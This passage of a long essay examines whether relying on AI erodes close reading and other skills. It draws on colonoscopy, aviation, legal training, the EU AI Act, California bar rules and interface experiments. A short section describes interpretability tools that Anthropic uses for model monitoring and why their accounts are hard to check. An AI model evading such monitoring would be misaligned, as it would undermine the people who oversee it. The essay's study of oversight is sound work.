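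Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that workload might explain the fall, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But that count includes only diagnostic examinations, and screening had stopped for much of the second period, so the total workload probably grew by less.

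Other measures did not clearly get worse, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, although this drop could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy stayed the same, but the doctors found only about 90 in total, too few to reveal a modest decline.

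Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest instead, in a letter, that doctors redirect their attention to other parts of the examination, which need not be harmful. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the matter.

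A Norwegian trial that took the software away altogether found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

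| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software. Once it was removed, their results, adjusted for differences between the doctors, were about the same as at the start. The experienced doctors' results barely changed at any stage, but the estimate is uncertain enough that their odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by as much as 24%. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a loss smaller than the one in Poland.

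The trial also had weaknesses. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. Their patients also tended to be older by then, and older patients have more polyps. The doctors had also been in the trial for many months and could have improved through ordinary learning. Either factor could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI. The software did not help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

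Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A Japanese study casts some doubt on that explanation. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at a hospital that had the software in half of its examination rooms. These doctors also continued to use AI for some patients, but their detection rate without it did not decline. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived got better. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part, more than in the other two studies combined. But over three years, the doctors could also have improved for other reasons.

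Only one of these three studies found a loss, so the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy is weak. Noticing a small growth that nobody has pointed out resembles one part of close reading, such as a lawyer noticing the word "solely" in the storage contract. But the lawyer must also work out what the word means for her client and defend that reading, while these studies measured only whether doctors found the growth.

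The doctors also kept practising. Even with the software on, they had to steer the camera and watch the screen, and in Poland and Japan they regularly did whole procedures without it. A lawyer who delegates the reading of every contract to AI gets no such practice and could lose more skill than they did.

### What pilots and accountants forgot

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows how to steer switched off. Yet most could still control the aircraft by hand, with few serious errors.

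They had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they had to abandon a landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. The pilots could operate the older navigation equipment, but some failed to consult their charts and work out what came next.

Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings that would normally alert pilots to the failure. When an altimeter gave false readings, every pilot said something was wrong. But five did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

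Close reading probably divides in a similar way. An experienced lawyer who delegates her reading will still recognise words and follow grammar, which she has practised since childhood. She may find it harder to remember on page 30 that a definition on page 3 limits what a clause requires, or to compare two passages that seem to conflict. These skills are closer to tracking a route and comparing instruments. No one has tested whether readers lose them first.

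The pilots' errors are also not firm evidence of deskilling, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that had flown without automation. However, all 16 pilots said they had received considerable training in the older method of navigation, so most had presumably once been competent at it.

About every two minutes, the pilots also reported what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their skills if they follow the route closely while the computer flies it. The correlation could also arise because inattentive pilots are worse at navigation, with or without years of automation. If Casner and colleagues are right, a lawyer who reads the contract alongside an AI's explanation would keep more of her skill than one who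 reads only the explanation.

Scientific American describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team followed a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a clearer case of forgetting than the Polish study, but the accountants had left those tasks to the system for years, unlike a lawyer who uses AI for some documents and reads others herself.

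### Why calculators did not ruin arithmetic

Calculators are the usual counterexample. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving. Many of these pupils were still learning mathematics, which suggests that a tool need not stop beginners from acquiring the skill it replaces.

But a pupil with a calculator still has to work out which calculation a problem requires. The chatbot in the Turkish school experiment could do that too, and pupils who had practised with it did worse on the exam. Margondai and colleagues draw a similar distinction between earlier tools, which took over storage and calculation, and generative AI, which also composes the answer. They present it as a hypothesis with limited support.

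Whether using AI for reading is like using a calculator depends on what the AI does. Someone who asks it to find every use of "solely" in a contract still has to interpret the results, as a pupil does with a calculator, but asking it what the contract requires hands over the interpretation as well.

Calculators are also so reliable that people rarely need to check them, so a society that forgot long division could still use them safely. But checking an AI's interpretation of a contract takes the same skill as reading the contract, so people who lost that skill could no longer notice the AI's mistakes.

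### How newcomers learn to judge a reading

This problem is most serious for people who have never had the skill. Cline argues in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* that junior lawyers learn to judge legal work by doing it themselves under supervision, and that AI is taking over the tasks they learn from.

One of these tasks is drafting. A junior lawyer writes a memo, a senior lawyer marks it up, and the junior revises it. A junior who has been corrected for misstating what a court decided is more likely to spot that mistake in somebody else's memo. A junior who has only ever reviewed AI drafts doesn't have that experience. Cline calls this a "bootstrapping problem", because reviewing a draft requires the expertise that drafting is supposed to build.

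A lawyer who follows citations from one judgment to the next gradually learns how the cases fit together, where courts disagree and which arguments a particular judge might accept. If an AI tool gives her the three most relevant cases and a summary, she gets her answer without learning any of this.

Lawyers also have to learn how sure to be, and they learn this partly by losing motions they expected to win. Cline thinks that AI answers, which are cleanly formatted and contain few hedges, will give junior lawyers less experience of being uncertain, and so a poorer sense of when a reading is open to dispute.

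Cline offers no new data, and some of the argument applies better to writing than to reading. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people acquire skills by attempting, failing and revising, and that nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings. But people do learn to read closely by examining finished texts. A junior who compares an AI memo line by line with the five judgments it relies on is practising close reading, and may do more of it than one who writes her own memo from headnotes. The students in the Minnesota trial were told to make that comparison, and using AI apparently did not weaken their understanding of the law.

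The risk to reading is therefore greatest when juniors review AI memos without opening the judgments. Cline's point about citations is stronger than the one about drafting, because someone who checks only the cases the AI selected will not discover a relevant case it missed or learn the surrounding law.

Cline goes further, claiming that a competent AI draft is, for learning, "worse than no draft at all." The Norwegian results do not support such a strong claim, at least for colonoscopy. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software and were no worse after they lost it. But each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the results are weak evidence about complete beginners.

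The same results do support another of Cline's concerns, that AI can hide a lack of skill. The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose by more than seven percentage points while the software was on, but they did not keep the gain. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI increased detection whatever the doctor's skill. A supervisor who sees only assisted results can't tell how well a trainee would do alone. Law firms would have the same difficulty with a junior whose AI-assisted memos are good.

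### Whether the old training worked

Cline's argument assumes that the old apprenticeship taught people to read well. A Canadian law teacher doubts that law school did. In *Should We Restrict the Use of AI in Law School?*, a column in the legal magazine Slaw, he writes that far too many students stop reading cases by January of their first year. Many prepare for exams with other students' summaries, known as "cans", and they get hardly any feedback over three years. An AI summary might let a student who has already stopped reading cases keep up with the course.

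The column gives no figures, but its description matches what other teachers reported about students and assigned texts long before chatbots. It suggests that AI may take less practice away from law students than its critics assume.

It is a weaker reply to Cline, who is mainly concerned with the first years of practice. The columnist himself says that a strong grounding in the law comes only after "a few years of practice and a lot of dedication." If students learn little close reading at law school, their first job matters more for learning it, and AI is now changing the work they do in that job.

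Some of that work taught juniors little. A junior lawyer who spends a month sorting thousands of emails by relevance probably learns little after the first few days, so her training loses little if AI does the sorting. She learns more from reading a line of judgments and having a senior lawyer challenge her account of them. Nobody appears to have measured how much juniors learned from either kind of task, so we can't tell how much of the old training was worth keeping.

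Firms are unlikely to keep giving junior lawyers tasks just because they are good training. Cline points out that firms adopt AI partly to reduce the hours that juniors bill, and those hours include both work that trains them and work that doesn't. Clients would be paying for training that may benefit another firm if the junior leaves.

### Why the loss would show late

Even if many newcomers stopped learning to read closely, the profession would change slowly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every member of a profession can read a source unaided. From this year on, 4% of members leave each year and the same number join, but only half of the newcomers can read unaided, and the others never learn.

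If leavers are a random selection of members, the share who can read unaided after *n* years is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96ⁿ. That is about 83% after ten years and 68% after 25. The table compares this with two other versions of the example. In one, the longest-serving members always leave first. In the other, leavers are random but newcomers learn from existing members, so the share of newcomers who can read unaided is always half the share in the profession.

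| Years | Random leavers | Longest-serving leave first | Newcomers depend on able members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 82% |
| 25 | 68% | 50% | 60% |
| 50 | 56% | 50% | 36% |

The three versions are almost the same for the first ten years but differ greatly after that. In the first two, the share never falls below half, because half of each year's newcomers still learn. In the third, which is closest to what Cline fears, the share keeps falling because fewer and fewer people can teach the next generation.

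Averages across a profession are a poor early warning of skill loss. A survey of all members after five years would show that about nine in ten could still read unaided, which might not worry anyone, but a test of that year's newcomers would show that only about half could.

Recovery would also be slow. In the first version, if training improved after ten years so that every later newcomer could read unaided, the share of members who could not would take another 17 years to halve.

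Real professions would differ from the example because some people who start without the skill will acquire it later, perhaps after an embarrassing mistake, and some experienced members may lose it. Close reading is also a matter of degree, so many members of a profession might manage a simple contract alone but not a difficult statute.

### When many readers rely on one interpretation

A profession doesn't need every member to read perfectly, because its members correct one another, but this works only if they make different mistakes. In a lawsuit, each side's lawyer has a reason to find what the other overlooked, and the judge can find what both overlooked.

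Suppose the two lawyers in the dispute over the storage contract, and the judge, each read it themselves, and each independently has a 10% chance of missing the word "solely". All three will miss it only once in 1,000 such cases. Now suppose they all read the same AI summary instead of the contract, and the AI leaves out the word 5% of the time. Each of them is wrong half as often as before, but all three are wrong together in one case in 20, which is 50 times as often. When that happens, nobody disagrees, so they have no reason to check the contract.

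One independent reader greatly reduces the chance that everyone misses the word. If the judge reads the contract and the lawyers use the summary, all three will miss it in only one case in 200. The judge still has to trust her own reading when both lawyers agree on a different one.

The example exaggerates the contrast, because human readers were never fully independent. Lawyers learn from the same textbooks and read the same headnotes, and physicists copied one another's misprinted references for years. AI users also don't all see the same text, since they use different models and ask different questions.

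But different models can still share a bias. In the test by Peters and Chin-Yee, models from Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek all tended to broaden the conclusions of medical research. If three doctors each used a different one of these models, they might all conclude that a drug works for a whole group of patients when the trial covered only some of them, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

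There is little direct evidence that AI makes people's interpretations more alike. In the poetry experiment, some people copied or closely paraphrased the AI interpretation on their screen. This is a kind of convergence, but it does not show what happens when people ask a chatbot their own questions, or whether they would read the next poem in the same way.

The harm from readers converging on one interpretation also depends on the field. In a contract dispute, a shared reading is harmful only if it is wrong or keeps a better argument from reaching the judge. Even a sound shared reading of a poem can lead readers to miss other parts of it. If most readers adopted the AI's account of "dangerous banks" in "Love Poem", for example, fewer might notice the phrase "every scruple".

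## What human oversight of AI needs from readers

Lawmakers and professional bodies are writing rules that depend on people catching AI errors, but a profession could lose that ability long before anyone noticed. Human oversight is people's ability to understand, check, correct or overrule what an AI system produces. When an AI system has summarised or interpreted a text, oversight requires someone to open the source and read it closely enough to see where the AI went wrong.

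### What European law assumes of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as certain tools for hiring, policing and the courts. Under Article 14, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

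- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- interrupt it or shut it down

These requirements do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The first date was originally in August 2026, but an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, according to the law firm Cooley.

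The act's list does not include reading the source. If a summary of the storage contract leaves out "solely", a lawyer can interpret the summary correctly and still not know that the contract promises less than the summary says. The requirement to watch for anomalies comes closer to requiring this reading, but she can detect the omission only by comparing the summary with the clause. The act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, and it allows exceptions.

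Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest measure, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions could not prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require only awareness instead of regulating the risk. They also see a mismatch between what causes the bias and who is responsible for reducing it. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how long a clerk has for each file.

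The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them, but it does not define competence. A court choosing a clerk for this role might accept a law degree and a course on the software as sufficient, without checking whether the clerk would notice a missing "solely". If law graduates gradually became worse at close reading, their degrees would not show it.

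Some uses of AI for reading fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the categories, and its *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples for courts. A tool that analyses the facts of a case and suggests to the judge how precedents apply is high-risk. A search tool that summarises published decisions is exempt because the Commission considers this a narrow procedural task. A tool that builds a timeline from the evidence is also exempt if it does not evaluate the material.

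The Commission reasonably focuses mainly on how directly a tool influences the decision. But an AI system can report the opposite of what a court held, as Westlaw's tool did with *Robers*, and a timeline can omit a crucial date. A judge who relies on either error could be misled as badly as by a draft decision, and Article 14 would not apply.

### What lawyers have to verify

American lawyers already have general duties of competence and supervision under their state's professional rules. California's bar has proposed adding AI to its rules. According to the ABA Journal, an early version of the proposal required lawyers to "independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" they used in representing a client.

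After public comments, the bar's ethics committee narrowed this in June 2026. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would require lawyers to use professional judgment about what they enter into an AI system and what it produces. The amendments would explicitly require them to verify only the legal authorities they cite. Before filing anything in court, they would have to make sure no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context".

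A lawyer has to read a case to know whether she has misstated it or taken it out of context, so the proposal requires close reading of cited judgments. It requires less for other texts. If a lawyer advises a client from an AI summary of the storage contract and cites no authority, only the general duty of professional judgment applies. The earlier wording, "any output", would have required her to verify the summary too, but also trivial things, such as a suggested reading order for 40 articles.

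The proposal would also require managers to make reasonable efforts to set policies on AI, and lawyers to instruct and supervise assistants who use it. If an assistant writes a memo from an AI summary of a judgment, a partner's approval of the memo adds little unless she or the assistant has read the judgment. The bar accepted comments on the revised proposal until 6 August 2026.

### Whether people can do the job

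Ben Green, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that they rely on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence he reviewed suggests that people often can't. They follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice, and explanations of how the algorithm works do not reliably help.

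Oversight is difficult partly because evaluating an output can be harder than producing one. A judge who decides alone whether to release a defendant before trial has to assess the defendant. If she also has a computer-generated risk score, she has to decide whether that assessment is better than hers, usually without knowing how the software works.

Green thinks ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes people feel safe about faulty algorithms and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review the case before the agency could go ahead. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

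Later commentators have mostly agreed with him about the problem. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight as a "panacea". Green has since stressed to the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green*.

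Newer experiments also give him some support. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 of them in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) notes that the losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. Oversight can still be useful, because an employer may not know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better on a given case.

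Oversight has purposes other than catching errors. Someone who loses a benefit or a lawsuit may want a person who can explain the decision and answer for it, even if the AI was right. But an official who has read only the AI's summary of the file can't explain much that the summary leaves out.

Green's argument is also weaker for texts than for predictions. An overseer can't check today whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, but she can check an AI's reading against the source if she opens it and knows what to look for, such as the word "solely" in the storage contract.

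### How many errors get through

The value of this checking depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often people check it, and how often they spot an error when they do. For every 1,000 AI readings of a text:

missed errors = 1,000 × error rate × (1 − chance of checking × chance of spotting the error)

Suppose a model reads 1,000 contracts and misreads 5% of them, making 50 errors. Lawyers check 60% of its readings and spot 80% of the errors in those they check, so they catch 24 errors and 26 get through. The table compares this with other cases. All the numbers are invented.

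| Case | Error rate | Chance of checking | Chance of spotting | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, stronger readers | 5% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 26 |
| Better model, weaker readers | 2% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Better model, stronger readers | 2% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Better model on unfamiliar texts, weaker readers | 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 90 |
| Better model on unfamiliar texts, stronger readers | 10% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 52 |

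An optimist about AI would point out that clients are better off in the second row than in the first, because 18 errors get through instead of 26. This is true even though the weaker readers catch only 2 of 20 errors. Someone who wants to preserve close reading would reply that only 10 errors would have got through if the stronger readers had used the better model. Clients lose about half of what they could have gained from the better model because the readers got worse.

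The difference is much larger on texts that the model handles badly, such as contracts in an unusual trade. If the model misreads 10% of these texts, the weaker readers miss 90 errors per 1,000 and the stronger readers miss 52. The optimist can answer that such texts are rare. If the older model's 5% error rate was an average over all texts, including unfamiliar ones, the better model with weaker readers leaves more errors uncaught overall only when more than one text in nine is unfamiliar.

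Clients may not care about the average, though, because disputes tend to turn on unusual clauses.

In this example, the failure to check matters more than the loss of skill. If the weaker readers became as good at spotting errors as the stronger ones but still checked only a fifth of the readings, they would miss 84 errors in the unfamiliar texts instead of 90. If they checked as often as the stronger readers but got no better at spotting errors, they would miss 70.

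People have fewer reasons to check a model when it is more accurate. Shen and Tamkin's results with programmers also suggest that people who let AI do the work may become worse at finding its faults.

The formula also leaves out the errors that checkers introduce by changing accurate readings. If the stronger readers in the first row wrongly changed 2% of the accurate readings they checked, they would introduce about 11 new errors, nearly half as many as the 24 they catch. With a better model, more of the readings are accurate, so checkers have more chances to introduce errors this way.

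### The case for letting the skill decline

If AI reads and reasons better than most professionals, people may have no more reason to preserve unaided reading than long division. The best evidence for this view in law is *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen professors from 14 American law schools wrote short answers to 40 contract law questions of the kind first-year students ask. They then compared their colleagues' answers with answers from two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, without knowing the source of either, and each time picked the one they would rather give to a student.

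The professors preferred the AI answer in 75% of comparisons, and even the professor least inclined towards AI chose it 56% of the time. They flagged about 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to hinder a student's learning, compared with 12% of the professors' answers overall and almost 40% of one professor's.

Longer answers tended to win, but length and style accounted for only part of the advantage. The AI also did well on hypothetical cases and policy questions, which require judgment and may have no single correct answer. These results are from models that Google has since replaced.

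However, the study tested tutoring rather than close reading, and it didn't give the AI or the professors an unfamiliar contract. NotebookLM could consult the students' casebook, but it lost to Gemini in most of their direct comparisons, even on questions the casebook answered. The models had probably learned enough basic contract law in training to answer without a source, but they could not have learned what a client's private contract requires.

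Salinas and colleagues also used an AI system, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, as a judge. They compared its choices with the majority view of the professors and found it about as reliable as the professor who agreed most with the others. They then used it to rank newer models, all of which beat the professors on average. Using AI to check AI in this way costs little, and a program does not get tired and skip cases.

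In the invented example, a second AI system that checked every reading and caught 60% of the errors would leave 8 errors per 1,000, fewer than the stronger readers leave. But if it shared the first model's weakness on unfamiliar texts and caught only 10% of the errors there, it would leave 90, as many as the weaker readers leave. Models from different companies can share such a weakness, as they did when they broadened the conclusions of medical research.

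Someone has to compare the checker's verdicts with those of people who can judge for themselves to find out whether it has such a weakness. Salinas and colleagues could trust their AI judge because they could test it against 16 professors. That supports keeping some people who can read well without AI and testing AI against them on new kinds of text, though it does not show that every lawyer needs this skill.

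### Where people can stop reading

In mathematics, people can delegate even the final check to a computer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 20 years of full-time work to read it.

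The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the Lean language and its main library of mathematics, certified Claude's proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lean's checker applies fixed rules of logic to each line and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so neither fluent writing nor the number of mistakes Claude made along the way affects the result.

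A computer can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a mathematician still has to read that statement and its definitions closely to make sure they express the Riemann hypothesis. One wrong condition could turn it into an easier problem, much as a missing "solely" makes the storage contract more generous. The statement is very short compared with the proof, and mathematicians agree on what it should mean.

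Software can check a few parts of an interpretation, such as whether a cited case exists or whether a quotation matches the source word for word. Fixed rules can't settle whether the quoted words support the claim. An AI judge can give an opinion on that, but its opinion doesn't carry the guarantee of a checked proof.

A lawyer could translate the storage contract into formal logic and have a computer derive what follows. If the rule is that the warehouse pays only when its negligence is the sole cause, and the fire had two causes, the computer will correctly derive that the warehouse owes nothing. But the lawyer would first have to decide whether the unlabelled solvent counts as a cause of the loss or only made the fire worse, and whether some rule of law overrides the clause. The parties are arguing about those points. Translation can therefore be nearly all of the work in a dispute over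 a text, though it is a small part of the work in mathematics.

Courts are the closest thing law has to a final check. They decide what a contract means for the two parties, and a higher court can correct them. But they are slow and expensive, and they act only when somebody disagrees. If both sides have read the same faulty summary, they may settle the case without discovering the mistake. Nobody can issue a binding ruling on what a letter or a poem means, so the only check on historians and literary scholars is other people who read the source and object.

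### What reviewers reward

Those other people can also judge arguments poorly. Asirvatham and colleagues ran a trial in November 2025 with 1,053 first-year economics and management students at a European university. They randomly assigned 13 whole classes to training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), both or neither. Four of the twelve authors worked for OpenAI during the study, one as a contractor.

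The training was a short game that taught students to explain why a cause leads to its effect and to state when their claim would not hold. Everyone then wrote up to 180 words of advice on how the university's merchandise shop could reach more former students. Master's students scored the advice from one to five, and three of them marked each piece.

ChatGPT raised the average score by 0.86 points, from an estimated 2.09 for students with neither ChatGPT nor the training. The training did not raise scores, but trained students explained more of the mechanisms behind their advice, more often said what would prove it wrong, and had more varied ideas. The markers tended to give lower scores to answers that explained mechanisms and stated conditions, and to unusual answers.

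They were following a marking guide for marketing advice, so they may have had good reason to prefer a conventional plan for selling sweatshirts. The same preference would be more worrying in people who review legal or scientific work. A memo that says "the warehouse must pay, unless the customer's solvent contributed to the loss" is more useful than one that leaves out the condition, but a busy reviewer might find the shorter memo clearer.

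The markers also agreed with one another more about answers that students had written with ChatGPT. An organisation might take such agreement as a sign that its reviewers are reliable, but it could equally mean that the answers had become more alike and so easier to score the same way.

Encouragingly for teachers, students who had both the training and ChatGPT still used what they had learned, and their advice was as varied as that of trained students without ChatGPT. But the training had ended only minutes earlier, so this is little evidence about habits after months of AI use. The students also never had to judge work by another person or an AI, so the trial didn't test whether such training makes people better at checking. Asirvatham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether students who used ChatGPT learned anything from it.

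### Reading about the inside of a model

Some oversight checks whether the AI model itself is doing what its developers intended, and this too increasingly involves reading. A language model works by passing very large sets of numbers through many layers of calculation. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's researchers have found it difficult to explain these mechanisms completely. They have had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already relies on these tools for some of its model monitoring.

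The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Checking a tool's output is also harder than checking a summary of a text. A lawyer who doubts an AI's account of the storage contract can open the contract and look for "solely". A researcher who doubts a tool's account of a model has no original wording to compare it with, only numbers she can't read. She has to test the account indirectly, for example by changing the activity it describes and seeing whether the model then behaves as it should if the account is correct.

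Close reading helps a reader notice when two accounts of the same activity conflict, or when a confident claim goes beyond what the test behind it showed. But she could read every word carefully and still be misled if the tool left out something that no one thought to test for.

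## Practices that keep readers able to check

Software designers, teachers, employers and courts can all help people who read with AI catch its mistakes. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from single-session experiments, which can show whether a practice makes reading faster or more accurate, but not whether people who follow it for years still read well.

### Highlighting the source instead of summarising it

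AI can point to parts of a source without replacing it. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Building a Better Lawyer* with 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student worked through three real complaints, the documents that start lawsuits. For each one, they answered detailed multiple-choice questions with the complaint still on screen, then judged whether the plaintiff should win and explained why.

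The researchers randomly assigned the students to work without AI, with a one-sentence AI summary, with AI highlighting, or with both. The highlighting shaded each word by how much it had influenced the model's summary.

Students with only the highlighting took about 30% less time than students without AI, averaging just under 16 minutes compared with just over 22. The summary alone saved no time, and adding it to the highlighting seemed to slow students down. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the questions correctly. The AI also made no measurable difference to students' opinions of the cases, the length of their explanations or how often they scrolled to the end of a complaint.

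It is not clear why highlighting helped. Students who had it did no better on questions whose answers were highlighted, so it did not help simply by showing them the answers. In a parallel study with the same students, highlighting did not change the share of time they spent on each part of a complaint. They seem to have read the same parts faster.

It is easier to explain why the summaries failed. A one-sentence summary of a disputed debt leaves out the state where the debt collector has an address. A longer summary might have saved time, but it would also have given students more reason to skip the complaint.

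The experiment provides little evidence about catching AI errors, because Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints for which two lawyers had judged the AI summary good enough to publish. Of the 100 complaints available, 58 met that standard. Nobody knows how the highlighting would have affected accuracy on the other 42. Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, employed two of the four authors, although a contract guaranteed their academic freedom.

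### Interfaces that make AI errors easier to notice

In *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) argue that software should help people notice the choices an AI system has made, judge them and recover from the bad ones. Designers usually focus on recovery, for example by adding a button that dismisses a suggestion, but the button doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed a problem.

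In an example from her own searches, Glassman asked Google how the chance of having twins changes with the mother's age, and its AI answer gave rates of 5% to 7% for women over 35. A second automated answer on the same page seemed to confirm these figures, but both answers had come from one website. When she opened it, she found the figures covered only women who had used fertility treatment, in which doctors often transfer more than one embryo. The answers had also left out the rate for younger women, which was higher.

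Another search, on how much folate to take during pregnancy, returned two answers that differed tenfold. Because they conflicted, she opened both sources and found that the larger dose was only for high-risk pregnancies. The earlier search had also left out essential context, but nothing in its results gave her a reason to look for it.

Designers could produce such conflicts on purpose. In their essay on judges, Nielsen and colleagues suggest showing several AI responses side by side and highlighting where they overlap. If two of four summaries of the storage contract mention "solely" and two don't, the reader will probably open the contract, but if all four omit the word, their agreement will mislead her.

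A more reliable approach is to keep the whole source on the screen. Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024), in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, had a language model shorten each sentence repeatedly by deleting words. Their software then showed the full text, with the words deleted first in the lightest grey. The darkest words still form grammatical sentences, so a reader can skim those and return to the rest.

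Eighteen people from a North American university read passages from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, with some words greyed out by software. They finished in about eight minutes, a minute faster than with ordinary text, and scored higher. When the software instead greyed out the most common words, they scored lower than with ordinary text. Greying out words can therefore help or harm, depending on which words the software chooses.

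In the storage contract, the software might well fade "solely", because the sentence is grammatical without it. Someone who skips the faded words would then make the same mistake as someone who reads the summary, but anyone who reads the full clause can still see the word in its place. One participant complained that the software had faded words that connected one idea to the next. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that readers can notice the AI's mistakes, but they did not measure how often readers do so.

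### Hints, and feedback on asking for answers

A chatbot can also leave more of the work to the reader. In the Turkish school experiment, a tutor that gave hints instead of answers prevented the harm that an ordinary chatbot caused. In Grace Liu's fraction experiment, people who chose to ask for hints did about as well afterwards as people who never had AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer learning modes that guide users with questions.

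Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Against Deskilling* that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and that people can get around the restriction by opening an unrestricted chatbot. They looked for ways to get people to ask for fewer answers while keeping the answers available.

In one experiment, 704 British adults practised fractions and then took a short test without AI. The AI assistant explained how to approach each problem and gave the full answer only to people who asked for it. Some participants received feedback between problems on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skill. Others earned points: ten for a correct answer with no AI or only general guidance, five if the AI had supplied an intermediate result, and one if it had supplied the full answer.

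| Group | Practice problems on which people requested the full answer | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

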